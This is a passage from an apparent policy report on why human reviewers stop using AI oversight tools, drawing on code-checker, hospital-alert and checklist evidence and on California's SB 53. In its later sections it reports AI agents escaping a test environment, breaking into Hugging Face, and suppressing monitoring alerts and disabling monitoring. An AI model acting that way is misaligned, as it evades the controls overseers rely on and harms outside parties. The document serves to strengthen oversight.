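### When a measure becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of reviewers' behaviour become less reliable once people try to meet targets for them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If managers reward weekly logins, engineers can open the dashboard and close it again. Rewarding quick decisions gives reviewers a reason to dismiss difficult alerts. A target for the acted-on rate could lead a tool's maintainers to hide uncertain findings, which would raise the rate but let more dangerous cases through.

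Mitchell and colleagues also point out that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge the reviewers' performance. A reviewer who feared this could leave each transcript on her screen for a few minutes before approving it, so her review times would look normal whether or not she had read anything.

The catch rate on planted problems is harder to fake if the problems are varied and realistic. Airport screeners have more reason to learn what the fakes look like when a low score means retraining. A reviewer could still catch every planted problem by flagging everything, so the team should also record how often she flags harmless cases.

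Companies can make their own figures look better too. A developer that tested its monitor only with crude attacks could truthfully report that nearly all of them reached a reviewer. GovAI therefore also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned model might attempt, but outsiders would need to see some of the attacks to judge this.

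## Design changes that keep tools in use

When people have stopped using an oversight tool, a developer can change when the tool's findings appear, how many there are and what people can do about them. The developer can also slow down approvals or assign them to someone else. The evidence on these changes comes from other kinds of tools, mostly code checkers at Facebook and Google and drug alerts in hospitals.

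### Showing findings while the work is open

Infer is a Facebook tool that checks code for faults such as likely crashes. Its team first ran it once a night on all of the company's Android code, went through the resulting list of possible bugs by hand, and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of the bugs, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

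The team then ran Infer whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, in which a colleague reads new code before it joins the shared codebase. Infer posted the problems it found as comments in the review, by default only those the change had introduced. Developers fixed more than 70% of the reported problems. Facebook gave a recent fix rate of about 80% when it released Infer to the public in 2015.

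Facebook's developers gave two reasons why reporting bugs during code review works better than sending developers a nightly list. A developer who receives a bug from the list has to drop her current task and work out what some other piece of code does, but during a review she is already thinking about the code. A bug in her own change is also very likely to be relevant to her, while the person who caused an old bug may have left the company. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), an important warning can also get lost in a task list, because one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting.

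This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the move changed which bugs developers saw as well as when they saw them. An old bug has already survived testing and perhaps months of use, so it may matter less. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) report that developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, compared with 21% of those found in the shared codebase. Chance can't explain Facebook's result, though. Even if developers had fixed two of 25 bugs from the list, the true fix rate would probably have been below about 26%.

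A check that runs during code review has to be fast. Facebook's Infer team aimed for results within 15 to 20 minutes, but checking a whole app could take more than an hour. Reporting only new problems during review leaves old ones in place, so Facebook still runs Infer on all its code for occasional clean-ups.

An AI developer could likewise show an engineer an alert while her agent's session is still open, or check a training environment when its owner submits it. But some dangers are visible only across many sessions, such as when an agent weakens several safety tests one at a time. A quick check of each session could miss the pattern, so the developer would still need a slower monitor and someone to read its output.

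### A limit on unhelpful findings

Google had also tried a list in 2006, when it put findings from FindBugs, a checker for Java code, on a dashboard that few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of them and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%.

Google's later system, Tricorder, posts findings from many different checks during code review. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh et al., 2015) defines an "effective false positive" as any finding that a developer chooses not to act on. The definition therefore includes correct warnings that developers choose not to act on, but excludes mistaken warnings that lead them to make the code easier to read.

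Anyone who dislikes a finding can click "Not useful". The reviewer can instead click "Please fix", and the code's author can apply a suggested fix. For each check, Google calculates

not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

In 2015, a check with a rate of 10% was put on probation, and its author had to show progress. The Tricorder team could turn off a check immediately if its rate was above 25%. By 2018 the team was disabling checks above 10% until their authors improved them, though it rarely had to remove one permanently. One of the researchers had originally chosen the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily".

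The button also helps a check's author find what to repair. After clicking it, developers can file a bug report with the finding's details already filled in, and they do so for 10% to 60% of clicks, depending on the check. In 2014, a new bug caused a surge in complaints about a documentation check that its author had worked to get below 10%. The author used the reports and click records to find the cause, and released a fix nine weeks after the bug appeared.

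By 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and authors were applying about 3,000 suggested fixes a day. "Not useful" received 250 clicks a day, about 3% of the three actions combined.

The not-useful rate doesn't quite measure effective false positives as Google defines them. Suppose developers see 100 findings, ask for or apply a fix for 19, click "Not useful" on one and click nothing on the other 80. The not-useful rate is 5%, or 1 of the 20 they responded to. If they ignored the other 80, the share of effective false positives is 81%, but if they fixed all 80 in their own editors, it is 1%. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that developers both ignore findings and fix them in their own editors, and that Google couldn't measure how many findings anyone viewed.

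The button therefore shows which alerts annoy engineers but often misses the ones they ignore. An AI developer could add one to its approval prompts and alerts to find out which rules irritate engineers, but it would also need to record what happened to the alerts where nobody clicked the button.

### Fewer and ranked alerts

Google's limit is based partly on the idea that people will trust the remaining warnings more once the poor ones are removed. Hospitals have tested a similar idea by removing drug alerts.

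Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a Baltimore hospital that turned off all its drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. They compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Acceptance, which meant that staff cancelled the order, rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The researchers then looked at orders with only one alert, where it was clear which alert staff were responding to:

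| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Drug-interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |

After the hospital removed intermediate drug-interaction alerts and kept the severe ones, the acceptance rate nearly doubled to 3.9%, but the number of alerts accepted fell by more than half. Staff may not have changed their behaviour at all. The hospital's earlier records didn't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. If 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe and staff already accepted 3.9% of those, they must have accepted about 1.5% of the rest. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have been enough to raise the overall rate to 3.9%.

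On those assumptions, the hospital removed about 224 alerts that staff would have accepted. Nobody knows whether any of them would have prevented harm, because the study didn't measure patient outcomes. Staff paid no more attention to duplicate-drug alerts and slightly less to allergy alerts, so removing thousands of interruptions doesn't seem to have freed attention for the remaining alerts.

A hospital can also keep its alerts but rank them by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two medical centres that used the same service to check for interactions. One centre displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous orders. Doctors there complied with 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other centre. They complied with all of the most severe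 alerts, compared with 34% at the other centre, but they had little choice when their orders were blocked. The result for moderately severe alerts, also 29% compared with 10%, is better evidence that ranking helps, though the two centres may have differed in other ways.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, reported in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024). The units switched, in random order, to a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. The researchers counted how often patients received those combinations, rather than counting clicks. The average fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% interval 5% to 18%). A German review, *Drug–drug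 interactions in critically ill patients*, adds that patients also had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff monitored more of the high-risk combinations appropriately.

Only five of the nine units had used such alerts before, so in the other four the trial added alerts instead of removing any. Some of the benefit may have come from those new alerts. The main result also covers only high-risk combinations, so it doesn't show whether removing alerts for milder ones increased harm. Studies of alerts often lack evidence about harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, lists 69 studies (13 randomised trials and 56 before-and-after or time-series studies), and 58 of them didn't report any effect on patients.

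Google's experience suggests that ranking findings by severity can keep broken checks from being fixed. Google removed severity ratings from Tricorder because it wanted to show only findings that mattered, and developers then began to report broken checks instead of filtering them out. Objective-C programmers, for example, had been hiding all the results of a style checker that was examining their files by mistake. A low rank can similarly let AI developers ignore a faulty rule when they should repair it.

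### Limits on on-call load

Removing alerts one type at a time can still leave too many. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, start from what one person can handle. Those at Google have planned for at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an incident takes about six hours on average, including the investigation and write-up. If a service keeps exceeding the limit, they can hand its alerts back to the developers who built it. The limit is a working practice, and no experiment established that two is the right number.

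The reasoning is more useful to an AI developer than the number. Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day for alerts, and needs five minutes to dismiss a harmless one and two hours to deal with a real one. Twenty alerts take her about 3.6 hours if one is real, but 5.5 hours if two are. A limit based only on the number of alerts could therefore leave her with more work than she can finish on days with more real alerts.

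The developer also has to decide what happens to alerts above the limit. It can add reviewers or pause some of the agents. If it leaves the extra alerts unread, the limit reduces the reviewer's workload, but real problems among those alerts can go unnoticed.

### Help with the next step

People may ignore an alert because it doesn't help them respond. When doctors override a drug alert, many of the reasons they can select are commitments to act later, such as by reducing a dose or ordering a test. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* notes that doctors must then carry out that action separately, and recommends building the action into the alert.

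Explaining a warning more clearly is often the easiest improvement. One of Google's checks warned developers when they passed the wrong number of values to a function that builds text messages. About once a week, someone reported that the warning was wrong, but it was always right. Developers didn't realise that the function accepted only one type of placeholder. The complaints stopped after the team added this to the warning. For another check, misunderstandings of the wording caused 75% of the bug reports.

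Google also attaches suggested fixes to many findings. After several checks first appeared in Tricorder, the number of problems they detect in Google's code fell or stopped rising. Those whose numbers only stopped rising mostly needed complicated fixes in several places in the code. For problems in existing code, Google sends the responsible team a finished change to approve. Of the surveyed developers who had received one, 57% were happy about it, 41% neutral and 2% unhappy.

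Code review also gives each finding an owner, the author of the change. To do the same, an alert about an agent would need to name the person who started the session, and someone else with the authority to act if the first person is away. The alert could also show the command the agent ran, the instruction that led to it and the files it affected, and include buttons to pause the agent or remove its access.

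A suggested fix can be wrong, and an engineer may accept it with as little thought as she would give to approving a command. A one-click option to pause the agent is safer because she can undo it. If the alert is about a problem with the model itself, there may be no known fix, but the alert could at least let her choose between further tests and tighter restrictions.

### Friction, rotation and separate reviewers

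The changes so far all make a tool easier to use, but deliberate friction makes approval harder so that people have to think first.

A randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that doctors responded as intended, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, to 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the control group. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

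Making an alert harder to override doesn't always change the decision. *Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?* describes a study in which doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist, who explained the danger, before they could override an alert. They still overrode alerts at a high rate. Some of those overrides may have been better informed, but the extra step took up both the doctor's and the pharmacist's time.

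Mitchell and colleagues propose gentler forms of friction for people who oversee AI agents. A reviewer might write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change her mind. They also cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. This is a serious problem when users control the settings. Many Claude Code users have already exempted commands from approval, and more might do so if the prompts were harder to answer. Friction probably suits the few irreversible actions that automated review leaves to a person, and the developer may have to prevent users from switching those prompts off.

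Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but they don't test these on people who review agents. The idea is plausible, since the nurses filmed at a children's hospital slowed down during their shifts and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Neither study tested whether a break helped. Even fully rested, the testers would still have missed most of the dangerous commands. Rotation would also bring in reviewers who are new to a project, and they will find it harder to tell an unusual action from a normal one.

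Another untested proposal is to separate the reviewer from whoever gains by approval. Google's code review comes close to this, since the reviewer can see which of Tricorder's findings the author has ignored and typically withholds approval until the author has dealt with all the comments. But the published results don't isolate the effect of this arrangement from that of Tricorder's other features. A separate reviewer has less reason to hurry, but she also knows less about the task, and colleagues who review one another's work may be too lenient. Since agents act far too often for a second person to check everything, a developer would have to reserve separate review for high-stakes actions.

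### When people reject warnings that are right

Rules like Google's have a serious weakness when the aim is safety. Keeping the warnings developers accept and removing the ones they reject may preserve trivial warnings and lose vital ones. Google's developers complained every week about one correct warning until someone reworded it. In 2014, 416 of the 716 "Please fix" clicks on an average day were for style-checker findings, which are easy to accept because the problems, such as overlong lines, are easy to fix.

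Suppose an AI developer has one check for untidy code and another for agents that try to change their own permissions:

| | Style check | Permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a year | 1,000 | 50 |
| Alerts worth acting on | 950 | 1 |
| Time saved by acting on each | 10 minutes | 2,000 hours |
| Time to read each alert | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Net time saved a year | 142 hours | 1,992 hours |

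The permission check is worth about 14 times as much as the style check, but engineers would have good reason to click "Not useful" on 98% of its alerts. A 10% limit on "Not useful" clicks would keep the style check and remove the permission check.

Google's limit makes sense for the problems it was meant to control. Most ordinary bugs take little work to fix later, and a bad check can make developers distrust the good ones. But the permission check helps only if someone recognises the one real alert among 49 harmless ones, and an engineer busy with other work may not.

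Facebook sends doubtful warnings about security bugs to security engineers instead of developers. Its tool Zoncolan comments directly on a developer's change only when that type of warning is highly reliable. Less certain warnings go to the security engineer on call, who can block the change. The rest go into a list that security engineers search during their own reviews. Over six months, this process caught 211 severe problems during code review and another 122, more than a third of the total, through the list.

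That list worked although Infer's had failed, probably because its readers were specialists whose job was to find such bugs. They could filter it by project and type of problem, and when they found a real bug, they advised the product team on how to fix it. An AI developer could similarly send the permission check's alerts to a small security team instead of to engineers. Reading 50 alerts a year would take that team about eight hours.

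Some warnings should still be deleted, but dislike alone is a poor reason. The hospital in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* asked doctors which alerts they found most problematic, then had its patient safety and medical information departments judge the risk of removing them. It removed two types, neither of which was the alert doctors had ranked worst. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for evidence that a patient can tolerate the drug, which suggests that the alert is wrong. An AI developer could apply the same standard by removing a rule only after an investigation has shown that the flagged behaviour can't cause harm.

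### When a quiet tool is safer

A monitor that raises fewer alerts can stop more incidents if reviewers respond better to the alerts that remain. But the total can hide a loss. Suppose a developer's agents have 100 dangerous sessions a year. In 98 of them an agent would destroy a few days' work, and in the other two it would leak the numerical weights that make up an advanced model:

| | Noisy monitor | Quiet monitor |
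|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Share of these that reviewers stop | 40% | 80% |
| Dangerous sessions stopped | 36 | 48 |
| Leaks flagged | 2 | 0 |
| Leaks stopped, on average | 0.8 | 0 |

The quiet monitor stops a third more incidents, but it doesn't stop the two leaks, which matter most. If it flagged those too, it would be better in every respect.

The comparison also assumes that reviewers will respond twice as often, which may not happen. At the Baltimore hospital, staff responded to other types of alert no more often after the change. If reviewers still stopped only 40% of the sessions flagged, they would stop 24 with the quiet monitor, fewer than with the noisy one. Seeded tests before and after the change would show whether their response had improved.

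A quiet tool is a better choice if the harm is reversible or another safeguard would stop it, but a worse one if engineers treat silence as proof that all is well or if the tool works only because it interrupts them. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, clinics first ran an alert about sinus infections silently, recording when it would have appeared, and then displayed it. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians typically took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. Other advice on caring for these patients hardly changed, so a general improvement in care is an unlikely explanation. This study compared an interruptive alert with no visible alert, but *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that staff also responded much more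 to alerts that interrupted them than to visible ones that didn't.

A developer can combine the two approaches by interrupting engineers only before irreversible actions, sending uncertain warnings to specialists and storing the rest. The developer should still check the stored warnings, but a small sample will seldom catch an incident. If 200 warnings are stored each week, one of them real, someone who reads ten at random each week will find a real one about once every 20 weeks. Planting examples of the danger would show much sooner whether the monitor was storing warnings it should have sent to a person.

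## Incentives, ownership and rules

Even a well-designed oversight tool takes time to use, and most of the benefit usually goes to someone other than the engineer using it. She can therefore have good reason to stop, even if she knows exactly how well the tool works and her company should want her to keep using it.

### A payoff example

Take the tool from the earlier example, which catches a real problem once in 500 uses and takes two minutes each time. Suppose each problem it catches would otherwise have cost the company 100 hours of work, 10 of them hers. On average, each careful use then saves the company 12 minutes (100 hours divided by 500) but saves her only 1.2. She could also open the tool and click through it in six seconds without reading anything. In minutes per use:

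| What she does | Time it takes her | Time it saves her | Net effect on her | Net effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the output | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | +10.0 |
| Clicks through | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Doesn't open it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who counts only her own time does best by leaving the tool closed. The company then gives up 10 minutes a day per engineer, or about 38 hours over a working year.

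Several changes would make reading worthwhile for her. If the tool took one minute instead of two, she would gain 0.2 minutes per use. If her manager treated each catch as worth ten hours of other work, reading would bring her 2.4 minutes instead of 1.2, which is more than the two minutes it takes. Giving her ten hours of extra work for each problem she let through would have the same effect, but only if the company could trace the problem to her. A deadline can undo any one of these changes. If it makes each minute matter three times as much as usual, the two-minute check is equivalent to six minutes of her usual time.

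Most engineers also care about other people. If an engineer gave her colleagues' time a tenth of the weight she gives her own, reading the tool's output would be worthwhile without any reward, as long as she believed the tool worked. Seeing it catch a colleague's mistake would help convince her.

Making the tool compulsory may not help. If the company punishes engineers who don't open it, an engineer's best choice becomes clicking through it without paying attention. Harsher punishment makes no difference, because engineers who click through avoid it completely.

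Penalties for missing planted problems can get engineers to read a tool's output instead of clicking through, but only if reading lets them find the problems. Suppose one use in 100 contains a planted problem, and an engineer who misses it has to spend two hours on retraining. Clicking through then takes her an average of 1.3 minutes per use, including any retraining, while reading still takes 0.8. But if the output were so confusing that careful reading caught only half the planted problems, reading would take an average of 1.4 minutes and she would go back to clicking through.

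### What companies reward

Research on the wider industry suggests that many companies leave this imbalance in place. More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible-AI work less priority than other AI development. The count indicates how often researchers hear this complaint, not how serious the problem is in a typical company.

The same review describes how checks become shallow when companies give them low priority. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to model development first, which leaves few people with the skills for fairness testing or interpretability. Those who do this work have to fit it into schedules and budgets set by product teams. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they had time only for superficial bias tests. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a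 launch. Some practitioners moved to better-resourced projects, and some of those who stayed feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. A team given two days for a two-week evaluation will do it superficially with any tool, so a better dashboard can't prevent this kind of nominal use.

Rewarding engineers for documentation seems to help them keep doing it. Before 2022, people who documented their models' risks mostly did so on their own initiative and got little credit for it. Deng and colleagues cite two later studies in which employers had made good documentation a key performance indicator for some practitioners, which motivated them to continue even though the work was laborious. Other studies in the review warn that documentation can become a compliance exercise. Even when an indicator ensures that documents get written, a manager still has to find out whether they changed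 any decisions.

Regulation helps teams win resources. Practitioners told researchers that they cite legal risk to persuade leaders to pay for the work, and even laws that have not yet taken effect can help. The argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. But in finance, human resources and healthcare, which laws already covered, companies often formally required fairness testing without providing the support or expertise to do it.

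Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up procedures that satisfy a rule but change little else. They cite Edelman's research on how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law. The companies built up human resources departments and procedures, which courts could treat as evidence of proper care even where their practices had not changed.

### Compulsory checklists in surgery

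Surgery has a tested example of a mandate, the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist, which teams go through around an operation. Haynes and colleagues tried it at eight sites around the world and published the results in 2009. *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. It also reports that hospitals have not always implemented the checklist well.

Ontario made the checklist compulsory in 2010, and Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths or complications there. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* puts the fall in Ontario's deaths at 8.5%, which could have been due to chance.

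Researchers disagree about the reason. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* attributes the result to a rapid rollout with little organised support. On this view, many teams in Ontario had the checklist but didn't really use it. The paper contrasts Ontario with South Carolina, where a statewide programme with sustained support was accompanied by a 22% fall in deaths. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, a study of a Chilean hospital, suggests that checklists may help most where standards of care are low, which would have left Ontario less to gain. But the Chilean hospital had high standards for its country, and its patients' odds of dying were still almost 30% lower after it adopted the checklist.

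The best evidence for organised support comes from Scotland, where hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Ramsay et al., 2019) covers more than five million hospital admissions and reports that deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6%. Other patients showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general probably doesn't explain the drop. But the study can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the rest of the programme. The death rate also fell more slowly after the rollout than during it, perhaps because staff paid less attention or because they had already fixed the easiest problems.

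Other results are weaker. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of 45,591 patients at 426 sites in 28 European nations. That study found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries. A survey of Ethiopian health facilities, *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist*, recorded deaths around the time of surgery in 17% of the cases where staff used the checklist and 43% of those where they didn't. A checklist alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and facilities that use it reliably probably have better staff and equipment too.

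The Ontario results suggest that a government can spread a tool much faster than it can get people to use it carefully, though death rates can't show how many teams ticked the boxes without checking anything. Approval prompts are probably even more prone to careless use than surgical checklists, because a surgical team goes through its list a limited number of times a day, with colleagues who can notice a skipped step, while an engineer may answer dozens of prompts alone.

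### What binds developers in late 2026

The most specific law on internal monitoring is California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets out four duties that bear on oversight tools:

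| Duty | What a company has to do |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Describe how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that models in internal use get around oversight |
| Follow the framework | Keep the promises it made there |
| Report on internal use | Send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
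| Report critical safety incidents | Notify the state within 15 days of discovering one, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

None of these duties sets a minimum number of reviewers or a time limit for responding to alerts. The duty to follow the framework comes closest to rewarding action, because it makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. But the company decides what to promise. If it commits to a decision on every serious alert within two days, the state can penalise it for taking a week, but a commitment to "appropriate monitoring" is very hard to break. The company can also weaken the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

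The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. A company could save more than that by understaffing its review team, although penalties for several violations could add up and a public case would harm its reputation.

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company discovers it. A developer that reads its alerts carefully will therefore have more incidents to report than one that leaves them unread, which may never have to report any. The framework duty partly offsets this by requiring companies to describe how they identify incidents and then follow that description.

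The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most kinds involve death, injury or at least a billion dollars in damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the law as a first step that gives governments evidence for later rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The law makes companies put commitments in writing, so an outsider who learned what happened inside a company could compare it with those commitments.

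Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's effect on internal monitoring depends partly on which models those duties cover. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for its most serious known incident. If so, the rules gave OpenAI little reason to act on warnings about that model. In the United States, companies had begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump by October, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball).

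### When a warning changes nothing

OpenAI's incident is a test of these rules. Constantin reports that in late May 2026 the company saw models escaping from a test environment and let the test continue. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Better detection could help with the signs it missed, but acting on the signs it saw required someone with the authority and a reason to stop the test.

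SB 53 did not require a report because, according to the state, the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that the company had told the public its tests took place under constant oversight. No court has ruled on these claims. *California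 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a response from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The lawsuit could give companies a stronger reason to act on warnings than SB 53's penalties do, because the attorney general wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. But a company that expects its records to appear in court may be reluctant to write warnings down. A rule that penalised unexplained inaction more heavily than a documented mistake would reduce that risk.

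### Owners, release gates and credit

Deng and colleagues recommend that companies make specific people responsible for responsible-AI outcomes and give them staff and a route for raising concerns. They base this largely on practitioners' accounts of problems that arise without such arrangements, such as documentation that nobody clearly owns, so there is less evidence that the remedy works than that the problem exists. Facebook's security engineers, who can block a risky change, are a more direct example of the remedy, but nobody tested how much that authority contributed to their results.

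An owner also needs a budget. If a monitor's alerts take 17 hours a day to review and its owner has one reviewer, she can only choose which alerts to neglect. Deng and colleagues similarly found that AI review boards are rare and often lack authority, resources or a place in the development process. An owner must also notice when a tool stops sending alerts. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An owner who only responded to alerts might have assumed that nothing was wrong.

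A release gate blocks a model's launch until the team has a tool's result. In the payoff example, the engineer does the work of checking, but most of the harm from not checking falls on other people. With a gate, an unfinished check delays the launch the manager wants, so the manager has a reason to give her time for it. Deng and colleagues report that responsible-AI work lasts longer when it is part of existing steps such as product reviews and launch gates, because teams under pressure readily drop optional work.

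A release gate can become a formality if the team only has to show that it ran the tool. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A company could apply the same standard internally by requiring a written decision on every serious finding, signed by someone who can delay the release.

Even a strict release gate would have come too late at OpenAI, where the harm happened during testing. A developer also needs gates for starting and continuing internal tests. For example, a test could stop automatically when an agent leaves its environment, and restart only when a named person outside the test team approves. The people running the test would then have to argue for restarting it, so doing nothing would no longer be the easiest response to a warning. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover decisions to use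 a model extensively inside the company, but it doesn't require a rule for stopping a test.

The documentation studies give some support for crediting engineers for findings, but anyone who works at it can write a good document, while finding a real danger depends heavily on luck. In the payoff example, about 63% of engineers would find nothing in a year even if they read everything. A bonus for each catch would reward the lucky ones and encourage everyone to report trivial problems. A manager could instead have a second person recheck a random sample of each reviewer's decisions, and give as much credit for a well-reasoned dismissal as for a justified escalation. This takes more staff time, but careful reviewers would not have to wait years for recognition.

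### Outside audits and protected reporting

An outside auditor has less to lose from an unwelcome finding than an employee whose launch depends on a favorable result. METR's tester found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, which is good evidence that outsiders can improve a tool, but it doesn't show that audits keep staff reading the tool's output.

California has passed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, which an analysis for the California Assembly calls "effectively super-auditors". The state's criteria for approving them are due in May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence.

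Under SB 813, courts may consider an audit when someone sues a developer over harm, but the audit doesn't settle whether the developer is liable. This gives developers a reason to pay for audits, but a company might buy one mainly for its value in court, which is the risk Edelman described. Deng and colleagues add that when a company commissions its own evaluation, it chooses what the evaluators examine and on what terms.

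*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that would go further. They include compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. They were not law when the governor released them on 18 November. To find out whether staff use a monitor, an auditor would have to do more than confirm that it runs, for example by using seeded tests and tracing a sample of real alerts to the decisions they led to.

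Protected reporting helps when an employee knows that her company is ignoring a tool and her manager won't act. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. If such an employee proves in court that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

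Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. This requirement does more than any other in SB 53 to keep a warning from being forgotten, because someone has to keep explaining what the company has done about it.

The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An employee who reviews alerts probably qualifies, but an engineer who sees her team clicking through approval prompts may not, though California's general whistleblower law still applies to her. It is too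 early to know how much employees will use the new protections, because the attorney general's yearly summaries of their reports don't begin until January 2027.
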